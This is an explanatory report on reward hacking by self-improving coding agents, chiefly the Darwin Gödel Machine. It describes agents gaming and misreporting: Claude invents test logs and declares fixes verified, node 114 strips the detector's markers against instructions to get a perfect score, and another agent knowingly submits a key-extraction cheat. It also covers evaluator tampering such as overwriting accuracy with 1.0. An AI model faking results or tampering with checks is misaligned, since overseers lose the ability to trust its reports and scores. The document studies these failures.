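# Reward hacking by self-improving coding agents: how it happens and how it is contained

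## How a coding agent improves itself, and what reward hacking means

A self-improving coding agent is a program built around a language model that edits its own code and uses test results to decide which versions to keep. The idea of a machine that rewrites itself is decades old, but working versions that use language models date only from about 2024. Research has grown quickly since then. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on self-improving AI of all kinds, 74% of them from 2026.

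A self-improving coding system uses test results to decide which versions of its agent to keep and build on. The people running it use the same results to judge how good the current version is. If a version scores well without programming any better, it looks like progress to them and the system builds later versions on it. This is called reward hacking.

### Agents, agent code and evaluators

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it can suggest a fix for a bug, but it cannot open the file, apply the fix or run the program to test it. A second program makes this possible by giving the model the task, carrying out the action specified in the model's reply (such as a shell command or a change to a file), adding the output to the text and calling the model again, until some rule ends the loop. The model and this surrounding program together make an agent. Chen and colleagues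 count a model in a loop with tools and memory as an agent, but not the same model called once.

The program around the model is the agent code, which much of the literature calls a harness or scaffold. It contains the model's standing instructions (the prompts), tools, memory and workflow. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the harness by function. One part manages what text the model sees, another steers the loop and stops it when the agent keeps repeating a failed command, another turns the model's text into commands and file edits, and another runs checks before the agent stops. Shah and Kathrotia report that when researchers run the same model in different harnesses, its typical failures vary with the harness's design, and the amount of text it processes per solved task can differ by a factor of ten.

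An agent's code is ordinary software, so an agent that can repair other people's software can in principle edit its own. Changing the model is harder because it requires retraining, which takes a lot of computing power. Most current systems leave the model frozen and rewrite only the code around it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way to score them. SWE-bench, the most important one here, takes its tasks from real bug reports and feature requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent receives a project's code and the text of the report or request, and changes the code to address it. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent has not seen, and the score is the share of tasks on which those tests pass. Researchers mostly use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened to exclude unsolvable ones. Another benchmark, Polyglot, covers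 several programming languages, and its tasks mainly require the agent to write a solution from scratch in a single file.

The tasks and the marking code make up the evaluator, which turns an agent's behaviour into a score. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, because a system can only produce a "better" version of itself if something defines "better". They trace every self-evaluation failure they survey to this dependence on an evaluator.

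A coding agent's intended objective is something like writing correct and maintainable code for projects it has not yet been tried on. No one can measure that directly, so designers measure the share of benchmark tasks the agent solves. This share is the proxy score, the quantity the system optimises in place of what its designers want.

### From proof to testing

The best-known early design for a self-rewriting machine used mathematical proof instead of a benchmark. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

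The machine starts with some ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code (including the proof searcher), the cost of each computation, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function. In its typical form the utility at time t is the total reward that the machine can expect from then until the end of its life at time T:

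u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

The searcher generates candidate rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof. It carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that doing so now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone, which includes the option of searching further and finding something better later. Because this comparison covers the alternatives that the machine might have found by waiting, Schmidhuber could show that an accepted rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

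To keep this guarantee, the machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof in a given formal system, and many others have proofs too long to find in the time available. For an agent built around a language model, the difficulty is more basic. Nobody has axioms from which to derive how a model will behave when it gets a new tool, so the way to find out is to try it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a testing tool that suits one setup and confuses the agent in another.

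Even a proof that a rewrite would raise utility would not have ruled out reward hacking, because it doesn't show that the utility function was the right one. In the formula above, r is an input that the machine receives, and a rewrite that provably raises r counts as useful whether or not it serves the purpose for which the designers chose r.

Earlier self-modifying programs that did not use proofs tended to rely on a person. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that generated and modified its own problem-solving rules. EURISKO's practical success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its output and pruned unproductive rules. Coding benchmarks made it possible to replace that user with an automatic test suite. This made the process much faster but removed the person who might have noticed that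 a high-scoring rule was worthless.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

Zhang, Hu and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine. Like Schmidhuber's design, it rewrites itself, but it uses a benchmark in place of the proof. It is called "Darwin" because it produces variants, tests them, and builds further variants from the survivors.

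A run begins with one deliberately simple agent. It has a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and editing files, which can edit a file only by overwriting all of it. In the SWE-bench runs, the agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its model. The system stores this agent in an archive and later adds its descendants. An agent's lineage is the chain of edits that led to it. Each iteration adds at most one new agent to the archive, as follows.

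The system picks a parent from the archive at random, with the odds tilted towards agents that score well and have few working children. The weight of each agent is

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + children)

where the score runs from 0 to 1 and "children" counts only those that can still edit code. The chance of selection is the agent's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. Once it has four working children the weight falls to 0.1, which is still about twice that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of its tasks (0.047). Weak agents thus keep a small chance of selection. An agent with a perfect score has none, because the rule admits only agents with room left to improve.

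Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It reads the parent's code, the log of the failed task, the parent's attempted solution, the benchmark's private tests for that task and the results of those tests. It then proposes one improvement, worded like a request on GitHub. It is instructed to make the improvement general, not specific to any one project or report. The parent receives the request like any other programming task, except that the code to change is its own, and the edited code becomes the child.

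Zhang and colleagues chose coding as the domain because editing an agent is a programming task. They explicitly assume that an agent that gets better at programming will also get better at improving itself.

Testing the child is the expensive part, at about $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks, so the system does it in stages. The first ten tasks check that the child can still edit code, and a child that passes attempts another 50. If it solves more than 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts a further 140, 200 in all. The first ten tasks all concern Django, a framework for building websites, and the next 50 are split evenly between Django and Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation. Zhang and colleagues took those 50 from a smaller version of the benchmark that its maker had designed to be representative. Still, for any agent that never reached the third stage, the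 proxy score in effect measured only how well it could fix two Python projects.

A child enters the archive, whatever its score, if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, the system discards it. In the SWE-bench experiment, 51.3% of the children kept the ability to edit code. The bar is deliberately low because an edit that lowers the score now may make a better edit possible later. The lineage of the best agent in that experiment included two versions that scored below their parents. However, the low bar also lets an agent with a harmful edit stay in the archive as a possible parent, as long as it still works.

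The agent could change its own Python code, which defined its prompts, tools and workflow. Zhang and colleagues kept the model, the rule for choosing parents and the upkeep of the archive fixed. The diagnosis step was also fixed, so the agent could decide how to carry out a change but not how the system looked for one.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, against 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, and from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Newer models have long overtaken the ones used here, so the improvement matters more than the scores themselves. The edits that produced it were ones a human engineer might have made. The agent learned to view files by line and to replace a passage without overwriting the whole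 file, and it began to make several attempts at a task and use a model to pick the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always chooses the top scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, keeps only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

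Without an archive, the system barely improved on SWE-bench and did not improve at all on Polyglot. The comparison with the top-scorer rule is more relevant to reward hacking, because it suggests that following the score less greedily can lead to a higher final score. The exact gaps call for some caution, because the repeat runs that Zhang and colleagues report cover only the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

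### What later systems changed

Some successors change how the loop uses scores, and others let the agent edit more of the system.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine is of the former kind. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's benchmark score only weakly predicted how well its descendants would do. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure and a lineage's later success was 0.285. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead rates an agent by the share of tests passed by the agent and all its descendants combined. That measure had a correlation of 0.778, after they excluded results that would have made the comparison circular.

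The resulting agent solved 56.7% of the 60 tasks, against 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine under the same conditions. That is a difference of two tasks, which is too small to be strong evidence on its own. The saving in computing time was clearer, at 517 processor-hours against 1,231. The agent could edit much the same things as before. Benchmark results also still guide the search, but they are now pooled over a whole lineage, so an inflated score for any descendant would raise its ancestors' ratings.

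Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hyperagents* that the fixed diagnosis step held the Darwin Gödel Machine back, especially outside programming, where being good at a task doesn't necessarily make an agent good at editing code. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both the part that solves tasks and the part that decides on and makes changes, and it can rewrite either. On Polyglot it did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rising from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 training tasks (the median of five runs). It did far better than the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine at predicting which research papers a conference would accept and at designing rewards for simulated robots. Its edits to its own improvement process included adding a tracker of past scores and a lasting memory of what earlier versions had tried.

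The hyperagent still could not change the evaluator, the task data, the model or the number of iterations. In the main experiments, it also could not change how parents were chosen. One stated reason for these limits was to "prevent evaluation gaming". Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe letting the hyperagent change more of the system as a goal for future work, and in a preliminary experiment they let it edit the rule for choosing parents.

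Other systems from 2026 differ in what the agent may change and how edits are chosen. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the agent may rewrite all the source code that runs it, while a fixed interface underneath calls the model, executes the commands and records the run. In *HELIX* (2026), the model changes along with the agent code. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the agent inspects how the various edits work and merges the compatible ones, without using task scores to choose which to carry forward. This removes the direct reward for a high score, but it replaces an external test with the agent's own judgement, which can also be wrong.

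### Reward hacking and tampering

Reward hacking means raising the proxy score without a matching gain in the intended objective. Suppose that a task asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and that the only test checks whether the list 4, 9, 2 gives 9. The following function passes:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    return 9
```

The test ran exactly as its author wrote it, but it was too weak to distinguish a solution from code that returns a constant. The same can happen one level up, in the agent's own code. An edit that stored the answers to benchmark tasks would raise the score of the agent and of every descendant that inherited the edit, without making any of them better at programming. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility because the diagnosis step in the Darwin Gödel Machine includes the private tests. They inspected the logs and the edits by hand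 and found no sign of it.

Tampering is reward hacking that alters the evaluator, its inputs or its records. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives an example in which most of the edits to the agent's code are harmless, but two lines replace the overall accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. Even if the agent solved only three tasks in ten and the tests graded every task accurately, the saved file will show a perfect score. If that file is also used to choose which version of the agent to keep, the false score makes the version with this edit more likely to be kept.

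Wang, Zhang and Shao use "harness tampering" for any change to the agent code that raises measured performance without a corresponding gain in real capability, which covers much of what this report calls reward hacking. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper uses the term "objective hacking". The narrower sense of tampering is useful because tampering and other kinds of reward hacking need different remedies. Keeping the saved accuracy where the agent cannot write to it would stop the two-line edit from working, but the function that always returns 9 would still pass until somebody wrote a better test.

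None of these definitions depends on what the model intended. Wang and colleagues require that an auditor be able to classify a change by comparing the code before and after it, without knowing the motive. This rule is sensible for self-improving agents because changes are selected only by score, so an accidental exploit is as likely to be kept as a deliberate one.

Some cases are harder to classify than these. An edit that taught an agent the conventions of Django would have raised its score in the early stages of the Darwin Gödel Machine's testing, and would also have been a real gain for anyone who works on Django. Whether to call it reward hacking depends on how much the edit helps elsewhere and on what the designers wanted, which they may not have spelled out. Tampering is usually easier to recognise, because it leaves a visible change in something the agent was not supposed to change.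 *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's own account of the project, reports a clear case from a side experiment on made-up tool use, in which one version reached a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

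## What the Darwin Gödel Machine did to its own evaluation

The perfect score came from a separate experiment that Zhang and colleagues set up to fix a fault in the agents. The agents' language model sometimes wrote out results for tests it had never run, and the experiment rewarded agents for not doing this.

Sakana AI presents both the fake test results and the removal of the markers as cases of the system hacking its reward function. These were separate incidents, not a single case of an AI faking its tests and then hiding the evidence. The frozen model produced the fake results in the middle of a task, and an edit to the agent code removed the markers in a later experiment.

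### The fake test logs

To run a command, the agents' model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has to reply with a structured request. Zhang and colleagues found that when earlier tool calls and their results had made its input very long, Claude tended to skip the request and write ordinary text that looked like a tool call followed by its result. The agent code received no request, so it ran nothing. The researchers call this hallucinating tool use.

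The Darwin Gödel Machine paper includes an example from a Django task about opening a PostgreSQL database from the command line. Claude wrote a command for running the tests and then wrote the output itself, including start-up messages, the names of six tests with "ok" after each, and a total time of 0.001 seconds. It then explained what each test checked and said the tests ran so quickly because they only simulated the database program. Finally, it declared the problem fixed and verified.

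Sakana AI explains that the fake log became part of the model's context (the text it works from), so the model later treated it as proof that its changes had passed. Claude has no separate memory of which results came from a tool, so if a fake entry looks like the real ones, nothing else in the context corrects it.

Sakana AI's label of reward hacking fits this behaviour poorly, because nothing an agent writes about its own testing enters its SWE-bench score. A fake log is more likely to lower the score than to raise it, since an agent that believes its fix has been tested will probably stop looking for bugs. The behaviour also didn't depend on self-improvement, because the same model could fake a log in an agent that had never edited itself. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often agents faked logs in the main experiments.

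### A run to cure them

The model stayed frozen, so any fix for hallucination had to come from the code around it. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 iterations to look for one. They kept the usual loop but gave each agent only three SWE-bench tasks and scored it on hallucination instead of tasks solved. They argue that three tasks are enough because an agent that fakes tool use on one task is likely to do so on others.

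An agent could score between 0 and 2 on each task, and its final score was the average over the three. The first point was for a log without fake tool use. The second was for using a tool in every call to Claude, and the scorer added it only if the log was free of fake tool use. The paper gives these as ranges and doesn't say whether an agent could earn part of a point. If each point is all or nothing, the scoring works like this:

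| What the log of one task shows | Score for the task |
|---|---|
| Claude's text imitates a tool call | 0 |
| No imitation, but at least one call to Claude used no tool | 1 |
| No imitation, and every call to Claude used a tool | 2 |

An agent with task scores of 2, 2 and 1 averages 5/3, or 1.67, which is the second-highest of the seven possible averages, after a perfect 2.0. Such an agent would have shown no detectable fake tool use on any of the three tasks. It would have lost one point because Claude replied at least once without using a tool.

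The second point presumably kept agents from avoiding fake tool calls by not using tools at all. But as Zhang and colleagues describe the score, it did not depend on whether the agent fixed the bug, so an agent that solved none of its three tasks could still have scored 2.0.

A scorer also needs a way to tell an invented log from a real one, since the two can look identical. The researchers therefore had the agent code write special markers into the log whenever a tool ran, alongside the tool's name, input and result. The scorer then searched the text Claude itself had written for these markers. Only the agent code was supposed to write them, so if they appeared in Claude's text, Claude must have been imitating earlier log entries.

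The method detects an invented tool call only if Claude copies the markers, so it would miss one written in another format.

While the agent edited itself, Zhang and colleagues hid from it the functions that searched for the markers. But the code that wrote the markers was in the agent's main program file, which the agent could change. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers, and the paper describes no other protection for them.

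A reader commenting on Slashdot's *AI Improves At Improving Itself Using an Evolutionary Trick*, a news post about the system, called it embarrassing that the researchers had given the tool under study "the ability to alter the means of studying it". That is a fair criticism of where they put the markers, although the agents had no access to the checking functions. Leaving the logging code open to edits could also help, because an agent that records its tool use more carefully can more easily notice when a call is fake. The more successful of the two agents the paper singles out came from a lineage that began with better logging of tool use.

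### Nodes 96 and 114

Node 96, named for its number in the archive, scored 1.67, the second-highest in the run. The first edits in its lineage improved the record of tool calls so that the agent could better detect fake ones. Later edits tried various ways of handling the fakes, such as deleting an invented tool call from Claude's text when the agent code could tell that no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues judge that node 96 addressed the problem "to some extent" without reward hacking.

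Their judgement is reasonable, but the deletion step is a less clear case. If the agent code deletes an invented test log before Claude rereads it, it prevents the actual harm, which was Claude mistaking the log for evidence. However, the deletion may also remove copied markers that the scorer would have found. If the scorer read the text after the deletion, the score could have risen even though Claude was inventing tool calls as often as before. Whether this is a cure depends on whether the designers wanted a model that never invents test results or an agent that never acts on them. The second is more realistic with a frozen model. The paper does not report how much of node 96's score came from this step.

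Three tasks are also weak evidence for the claim. An agent that faked a tool call on half of all tasks, independently each time, would have a one-in-eight chance of faking none on three tasks, so several agents in a run of 150 could do so by luck. Zhang and colleagues note that the fault tends to recur across tasks, which makes such luck less likely. But they report no result for node 96 on any other tasks, so the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

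Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but Zhang and colleagues found that it had not solved the hallucination problem. In the modification that produced it, the agent's code stopped writing the markers, which disabled the detection. It therefore scored one point higher, on a single task, than an agent that had made some progress on the fault.

The rule for choosing parents, which in the main experiments excludes any agent with a perfect score, may have limited the damage by accident. If Zhang and colleagues rescaled the new score to run from 0 to 1 and kept the rule, node 114 could not have become a parent. An agent that made the same edit but lost one point elsewhere could have. With a score of 1.67 before rescaling and no children, it would have had a selection weight of about 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, so the system would have been very likely to build on it.

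### What the code change did

Zhang and colleagues print the edit that led to node 114. Before the edit, the agent code logged each tool call as three entries, for the tool's name, input and result, each labelled with one of the special markers. Afterwards, it logged the same information in a single entry with ordinary field names. The edit made a similar change to the code that records Claude's reply to a tool result. According to a comment in the new code, the purpose was to use a structured format "instead of text markers".

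Real tools still ran and the log still recorded what they did, but the edit had removed the markers the scorer searched for. Claude now had no markers in the log to copy, so an invented tool call would no longer contain any. The search found nothing, which the scorer treated as proof that no hallucination had occurred. The paper says only that the edit bypassed the detection function, so this explanation is inferred from how detection worked.

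A perfect score also required a tool in every call to Claude, but Zhang and colleagues do not say how the scorer checked this for an agent whose log no longer marked tool use. If the scorer had also relied on the markers for this, node 114 should have lost its second point on every task once the markers were gone.

The edit was tampering in the narrow sense, because it altered an input to the evaluator. The hidden checking functions ran exactly as the researchers had written them. Hiding these functions kept the agent from reading or rewriting them, but they still relied on a log that the agent's own code produced.

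The edit also broke the researchers' explicit instruction not to change the markers, according to both the paper and Sakana AI's page. Neither source includes the wording of the instruction or the prompt that contained it, which matters for the question of intent.

### Deliberate cheating, or a tidy-up that scored well

The published accounts differ in how much intent they imply. The paper mostly describes the effect, which is that the agent removed the markers and so bypassed the detection. Sakana AI uses the word "sabotaging" and calls for more work to prevent the model from "attempting to cheat". The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code* goes further, reporting that the system "deliberately" removed the markers.

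On that reading, one of the models had worked out that the detector relied on the markers and removed them for that reason. Alternatively, a model may have tidied some logging code, as programmers often do, and accidentally stopped the detector from working. The selection process would then have ranked the result at the top even though no model had aimed for it.

The best evidence for deliberate cheating is that the agent broke an instruction to leave the text markers alone. The comment in the new code mentions the markers that the code replaces, so the agent did not remove them by accidentally dropping a line. The instruction would also have given a model reason to think that the markers mattered to somebody, even though it could not see the checking functions. Zhang and colleagues saw more reward hacking when the agent could see those functions, which suggests that some of the hacks in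 the wider project used knowledge of the check.

The edit looks more like a tidy-up than an attempt to defeat the detector, which would have taken a much smaller change. It reorganized the information without removing any, and its comments describe a change of format. Logging changes were also normal in this run, since node 96's lineage began with them. The model may have overlooked one instruction among many in a long prompt, but that is only a guess.

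The perfect score is weak evidence about motive. The system tried 150 edits and ranked the results. If any edit disabled the detector, whether by accident or design, the resulting agent would rise towards the top, where the researchers were most likely to examine it. We would therefore expect them to find an edit that looks perfectly aimed at the score even if none of the models was aiming at it.

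Research on other systems shows that models sometimes change agent code unnecessarily. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) studied models that propose safeguards for an agent in a task involving illegal chess moves. When the record contained a real illegal move, all five models switched on the right safeguard in 60 out of 60 runs. But they also added safeguards against failures that had never happened. The paper concludes that this was not reward hacking, because the unneeded safeguards did not raise the score. An unnecessary edit is therefore weak evidence that a model was trying to raise a score. The comparison is loose, however, because adding a needless safeguard differs from removing something after being told to leave it alone.

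It is also unclear which model's intent is in question. In the main experiments, o1 wrote the request for each edit and Claude carried it out. Zhang and colleagues say they kept the other settings for this run, so the models probably had the same roles. If o1 asked for structured logging without having seen the instruction about the markers, and Claude complied, the markers could have been removed without either model planning to deceive the scorer. If o1 had read the instruction and asked for the markers to be removed anyway, the case for deliberate cheating would be much stronger. The paper prints the requests behind two agents from its main SWE-bench run, but not the one behind node 114.

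A code change can show what the agent code did before and after, that the edit removed something the instructions protected, and that the removal disabled the check, but not why a model wrote it. A model trying to defeat the detector could have produced the same lines as a model that was only trying to improve the log format.

The text a model writes while it works can reveal more about whether it recognised a shortcut. *Tmax* (2026) reports two clear cases of reward hacking, found in a light check of test runs by a small model trained to carry out tasks in a command-line environment. One task required the agent to recover a cipher's secret key by analysing the cipher from outside. The agent took the key from the cipher's internal data, wrote that its solution "cheats" and needed fixing, and submitted it anyway. In the other case, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process,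 replaced them with placeholders and wrote the expected results by hand, reasoning that the grader would probably check only the final state. Both attempts scored zero, but the text is good evidence that the model recognised the shortcuts. No such evidence has been published for node 114, whose score did rise.

Similar evidence about node 114 may exist. In the paper's repository, Zhang and colleagues link to a folder that they say holds all the model output logs from the published experiments. The most useful records would be the request behind node 114 and the text Claude wrote while carrying it out. Another test would be to give the same models the same code and instruction, remove the reward for a high hallucination score, and count how often they still replace the markers. If they did so just as often, that would strongly support the tidy-up explanation.

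It is well established that the edit broke an instruction and defeated the check, but the published evidence does not show that the model did this deliberately. A definition of tampering like the one Wang and colleagues used in their later audit of the same system's runs does not require intent. The motive does affect which remedies might work. A clearer or better-placed instruction could have prevented a careless rewrite, but it would be less effective against a model that had understood the instruction and was looking for a way to raise the score.

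### Hidden and visible checks

Zhang and colleagues report that reward hacking occurred more often when they did not hide the checking functions. This is potentially one of the experiment's more useful findings because it compares two ways of running the same kind of system. However, the paper covers it in one sentence and does not give the rate for either condition, the number of agents the researchers tested with the functions visible, or whether they did so in a full run or in shorter trials.

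Without those numbers, the size of the effect is unknown. If 30 agents in 150 hacked the score with the functions visible and only one did with them hidden, hiding them would be a strong protection, but if the counts were three and one, the difference could easily be chance. It is plausible that hiding the functions reduces hacking, since an agent that can read the check can look for its weak points directly.

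The number of cases with the functions hidden is also uncertain. The paper describes node 114 as a single example, while Sakana AI writes that the system removed the markers "in some cases". Sakana AI also reports that the system found real solutions in "many instances", but the paper describes only node 96 in detail. Neither source gives a count, so we cannot tell how common tampering was compared with real solutions.

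### How the researchers noticed

Sakana AI credits the discovery to the archive's record of every change. The researchers could trace node 114 back to the edit that produced it and see that the markers were gone. Neither Sakana AI nor the paper mentions an automatic warning. The score showed no sign of a problem, because the edit had made it perfect.

Sakana AI says this case was easy to detect, and several circumstances helped. The researchers had written the markers themselves, the edit was short, and the affected agent was at the top of the ranking. The same edit would have been harder to spot inside a large rewrite, or in an agent whose ordinary score gave nobody a reason to inspect it.

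In the main text of the paper, Zhang and colleagues state that they found "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" in the agents, and that the edits were "primarily" about improving coding ability. Read narrowly, this is compatible with node 114, whose edit harmed nothing outside the experiment and has not been shown to be malicious. But the edit did disable a check that the researchers had told the system to leave alone, so their statement should not be taken to mean that no tampering occurred. Sakana AI's claim that the changes focused "solely" on coding ability is harder to defend, because its own account describes the removal of the markers a few paragraphs later.

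Zhang and colleagues are more careful in the code repository's warning. They call overtly malicious actions highly unlikely with the models they used, but add that the generated code may still behave destructively because of limits in the models' capability or alignment. That allows for harm without a motive, which is also a possible explanation for node 114.

Some later accounts add details that the paper does not report. The paper describes no repair, but an online lesson titled *Darwin Godel Machine* says the researchers restored the markers and added a separate check that the agent could not edit. The lesson also says the agent "discovered" how the scoring worked, although the researchers had hidden the checking functions and do not report that the agent learned what those functions did. Readers relying on the lesson would wrongly conclude that the researchers had tested a fix and found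 the agent's motive.

Mindplex's *The AI That Rewrites Its Own Soul* (2026) makes a different mistake when it says that node 114 deleted "secret" logging code. The logging code was part of the agent's own program, and the instructions openly said not to change the markers. Only the functions that searched for the markers were secret. Matthew Hutson's article in *IEEE Spectrum*, which Slashdot quotes, is closer to the paper. It says that the run partially alleviated the problem and that one agent hacked the method for tracking it.

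Zhang and colleagues explain node 114 as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but they don't offer a fix.

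## Why selecting on a score tends to reward flaws in the score

Goodhart's law fits node 114 well. But a single tampered agent in a run of 150 edits could be a fluke, so it does not show that more are to be expected. Whether it was a fluke depends on how the score diverges from the objective, and on what happens when a system searches through many edits and builds on the ones that score best.

### How a score and an objective come apart

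Most of the theory of reward hacking comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward with a proxy and look at policies, which are ways of acting. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

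proxy value of A < proxy value of B, but true value of A > true value of B

Switching from A to B then looks like progress but makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. Nodes 96 and 114 are such a pair, with agents in place of policies, if Zhang and colleagues are right that node 96 reduced the hallucinations and node 114 did not.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a house whose owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally. If the robot gets a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the proxy is incomplete but unhackable, because leaving the kitchen dirty can at most cancel out the gain from cleaning one other room. If it gets a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two clean. A proxy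 can also be hackable if it gives equal points to rooms of unequal value. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, but each room earns one point, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth more than both together.

A coding benchmark leaves out whatever its tests do not check, such as whether the code is readable or secure, and it counts every task equally, regardless of how much each fix matters to users.

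Skalse and colleagues' main result is that almost every proxy can be hacked if the program may choose any policy, including random ones. The only exceptions are a proxy that gives every policy the same value, which is useless, and one that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

The reason is easiest to see for policies that begin with a coin flip. Suppose a weighted coin decides whether to follow a policy that is best on both rewards or one that is worst on both. As the chance of following the best one rises, so do both values. For any other policy X, some weighting of the coin matches X's true value and some weighting matches its proxy value. If these weightings give a 60% and a 70% chance of following the best policy, then a 65% chance gives a higher true value than X but a lower proxy value, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if the two weightings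 are the same for every X, which means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

This does not settle the matter for self-improving agents, because a run tests only a limited number of them. Skalse and colleagues also prove that for any finite set of policies that are not all alike, there is a useful unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. This result is of little help to a designer, who has to choose the benchmark before knowing which agents the run will produce, but it means the benchmark could happen to rank those agents well.

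They also warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that their definition is arguably too strict because it counts a proxy as hackable even if no search would ever find the policies it misranks. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour, and defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that breaks that correlation and leaves the true reward lower than before. This definition fits coding benchmarks better. Among ordinary agents, a higher SWE-bench score probably does mean better programming, but problems start when a system searches for high scores.

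The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975, observing that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the regressional variant, the score is the true quality plus noise, so picking high scores also favors candidates whose scores were raised by noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best.

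In the extremal variant, the score tracks quality over the usual range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than their design allows. A coding benchmark with a few faulty tests that reject correct solutions would behave similarly. Higher scores would indicate better agents up to a point, but an agent could reach 100% only by cheating.

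The causal variant involves changing the measure directly, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. In the adversarial variant, someone else with different goals exploits the measure. The usual example is a possibly untrue story that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Node 114 changed the measure directly, but the published evidence doesn't settle whether the case is causal or adversarial, because that depends on motive. If the edit was a blind step in the researchers' own search, the case is closer to causal, since their own process spoiled their measure. It is closer to adversarial if a model removed the markers to get a better score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left adversarial effects out of its analysis because the models it studied were too weak to manipulate a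 proxy, a reason that no longer holds for agents that can rewrite their own logging code.

### Lucky scores rise to the top

The regressional variant needs no exploit at all. Suppose that a run produces 80 agents and that each of them truly solves 40% of tasks, so there is no progress to find. The system tests every agent on 60 tasks. This is an illustration, not a model of any actual run, and it treats each attempt at a task as an independent draw. The standard deviation of an agent's score is then

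√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) ≈ 0.063

or 6.3 percentage points, which is just under four tasks. The highest of 80 such scores lies, on average, about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, at about 55%. The run would seem to have improved the agent by 15 points when nothing had changed.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, about half of the edits broke the agent, leaving roughly 41 scores to choose from instead of 80. This makes little difference, since the best of 41 would still reach about 54%. The example somewhat overstates the noise because real tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that nearly always solves the easy ones and nearly always fails the hard ones will get similar scores each time.

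Testing the top agent on more tasks removes much of the luck from its score. If the 55% agent attempted another 140 tasks, as promising agents did in the Darwin Gödel Machine's last stage of testing, it would solve about 40% of them, and its score over all 200 would fall to about 45%. Zhang and colleagues set the 40% threshold for this stage in light of the noise they had seen in preliminary runs.

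Luck also makes real progress look larger than it is. Suppose that the agents' true abilities also vary around 40%, with the same standard deviation as the noise. The best of 80 scores would then be about 62%, but the agent with that score would truly solve about 51% of tasks. That agent is much better than average, but half of its apparent lead is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most basic Goodhart effect and the one that "cannot be avoided", since no practical measure is exact.

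Luck alone cannot explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. If all 80 agents had a true solve rate of 20%, the best score among them on 60 tasks would have been only about 33%. By the same calculation, there is good reason to doubt small differences, such as the two-task gap between the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent and its rival.

### Many edits make rare flaws likely

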